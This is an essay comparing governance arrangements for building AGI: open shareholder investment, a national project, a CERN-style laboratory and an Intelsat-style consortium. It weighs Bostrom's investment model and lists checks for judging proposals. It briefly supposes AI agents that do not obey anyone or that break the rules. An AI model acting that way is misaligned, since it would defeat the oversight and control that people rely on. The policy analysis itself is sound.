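| **Open global investment** | People everywhere share profits and votes, and owners put safety first. The poorest depend on others to hold shares for them. | The companies of 2026 are fast and easy to invest in, but founders hold many of the votes and safety rules are mostly voluntary. | Listed companies with binding rules, real audits and wider voting rights. Existing companies could accept this, and much of it is quick. |
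| **Manhattan Project** | A wise government builds AGI safely and shares the benefits, but most of humanity has no vote. | Built the bomb quickly and in secret, with almost no oversight. | A national project under courts and Congress. Good security, but current owners would resist and rival states would race harder. |
| **CERN** | All states share one laboratory and close their other projects. Every country has a say. | Many countries cooperate on physics, with no dangerous secrets to guard and no companies to outrun. | A laboratory of allied states that works alongside companies. Costly, slow to set up and hard to secure. |
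| **Intelsat** | All states share costs, returns and control, but those that invest more have more votes. | Built its network and paid its members, though the United States dominated it at first and the Soviet Union set up a rival. | Allied governments own a developer and hire companies to do some of the work. More legitimate than a foreign company, but needs a treaty and public money. |
| **Order, best first** | CERN, Intelsat, open investment, Manhattan | Intelsat, CERN, open investment, Manhattan | If AGI comes soon: open investment, Manhattan, Intelsat, CERN |

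In the ideal column, incentive compatibility hardly matters because everyone is willing to cooperate. Good behaviour would also remove many of the differences between the arrangements. For example, perfectly generous American officials would share the benefits of a national project with the whole world. But they could not give foreigners a vote without changing the arrangement, so the Manhattan model still comes last.

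A joint laboratory modelled on CERN ranks first only if we assume that states will close their other projects. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) makes this condition explicit by proposing a single international facility for advanced AI together with a moratorium on such work everywhere else. Without the moratorium, the joint laboratory would be one more project competing to build advanced AI.

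States might build up the necessary trust step by step. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that rival countries could raise their investments in a joint project in turn. If two countries each put in $10 billion, then $20 billion, then $40 billion, each would find it harder to pay for a secret project of the same size. But the paper warns that a CERN for AI could be among the most radical expansions of international power in history, and that nobody has agreed how to govern it.

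The middle column makes Intelsat and CERN look better than it should, because neither had to control anything as dangerous as AGI. They show that states can share ownership of an expensive technology, but not that states would share one that might decide a war.

Open investment comes first in the last column only if companies submit to limits that cost them money. If they treated the audits as a formality and lobbied successfully against binding rules, a national project with serious oversight might be safer. Open investment also depends on foreign investors believing that the host government will respect their shares. Otherwise, rival states have little reason to slow down, and the arrangement becomes ordinary private development. With ten or fifteen years to negotiate, an Intelsat for AGI could rank above open investment, since the main objection to a treaty is the delay.

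Comparing an ideal version of one arrangement with the actual version of another is a mistake. Someone who prefers a CERN for AGI because today's companies are reckless has made it, and someone who prefers open investment because the United Nations is slow may have made it too, by idealizing open investment instead.

### Objections to the investment model

Critics object most to giving shareholders control when humanity's survival is at stake. Shareholders usually want profits, and competition pushes companies to release products quickly. Bostrom expects shareholders to focus less narrowly on profit with AGI because it would affect their lives in so many other ways. He would also let the government keep the power to block unsafe products.

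His first answer works better for small shareholders than for large ones. Suppose a delay would cost a $2 trillion company $50 billion and lower everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Someone with $1,000 in shares would lose $25, a low price for that much safety. Someone with 1 per cent of the company would lose $500 million and might well vote against the delay. Wide ownership could therefore make a company more cautious, but only if small shareholders have enough votes and use them. Asset managers vote on behalf of many small shareholders, and Bostrom notes that three such firms control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies.

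He accepts that unequal ownership is a problem. People in poor countries would have very little influence, but he argues that they would have even less under a national project or in a privately held company. He adds that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them. This is a good answer to someone who prefers one of those two rivals, but a weaker one to someone who prefers Intelsat, where even a poor country had a vote in one of the chambers.

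Other critics object to rewarding founders and early investors for developing a technology that may have made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that they acted under the existing rules, and that the presumption should be against confiscating their gains afterwards. Governments could still tax very large gains more heavily, as long as the rates stay well below 100 per cent. The dispute became public when Anthropic listed its shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that an open letter called the offering a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good". It also reports that each of the seven founders is worth over $20 billion and that they have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. The pledge would leave each with about $4 billion, and it doesn't address their voting power.

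People may also have reason to doubt an American promise not to seize the company. Bostrom points out that foreigners still lend to the United States at ordinary interest rates, which suggests that they trust its financial commitments more than its other promises. But seizing an AGI company, unlike seizing lenders' money, might give the United States a military advantage, so the government would be most tempted to break its promise when keeping it mattered most.

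A temporary arrangement may also become permanent. If an AGI company grew richer than most states, its owners could block the reforms that Bostrom expects people to need later. His safeguards against seizure would make this worse, because they would protect the company from good governments as well as bad ones. A law that let the safeguards expire after ten years would reduce the danger, but investors would trust the safeguards less.

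Finally, the model doesn't ensure that AI agents will obey anyone. Bostrom says all the rival models for developing AGI share this problem. Critics reply that an international agreement to halt development would address it directly, and Bostrom accepts that people who want to stop AGI should look for a different proposal.

### Checks for any proposal

People with different values can agree on some of the tests for an arrangement. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, don't choose between political ideologies. They ask instead which aims should get more weight than usual, on almost any view, if superintelligence is coming, and sort these aims under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Efficiency, for example, includes avoiding destruction by AI and failures of coordination between states. Combined with the three comparisons, their approach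 suggests the following checks:

- Is the author describing an ideal arrangement, one that has existed or the best feasible one, and are its rivals in the same form?
- Does the author expect officials, managers and investors to behave equally well under every arrangement?
- Who gets the profits, and who gets the votes?
- Who can stop a dangerous system, and would they be under the same pressure as the people building it?
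- How much serious safety work would the arrangement pay for?
- Could people set it up before AGI arrives?
- What happens if they manage only half of it?
- Does it still work if another state or company refuses to join, or if AI agents break the rules?
- How could people replace it if it went wrong?
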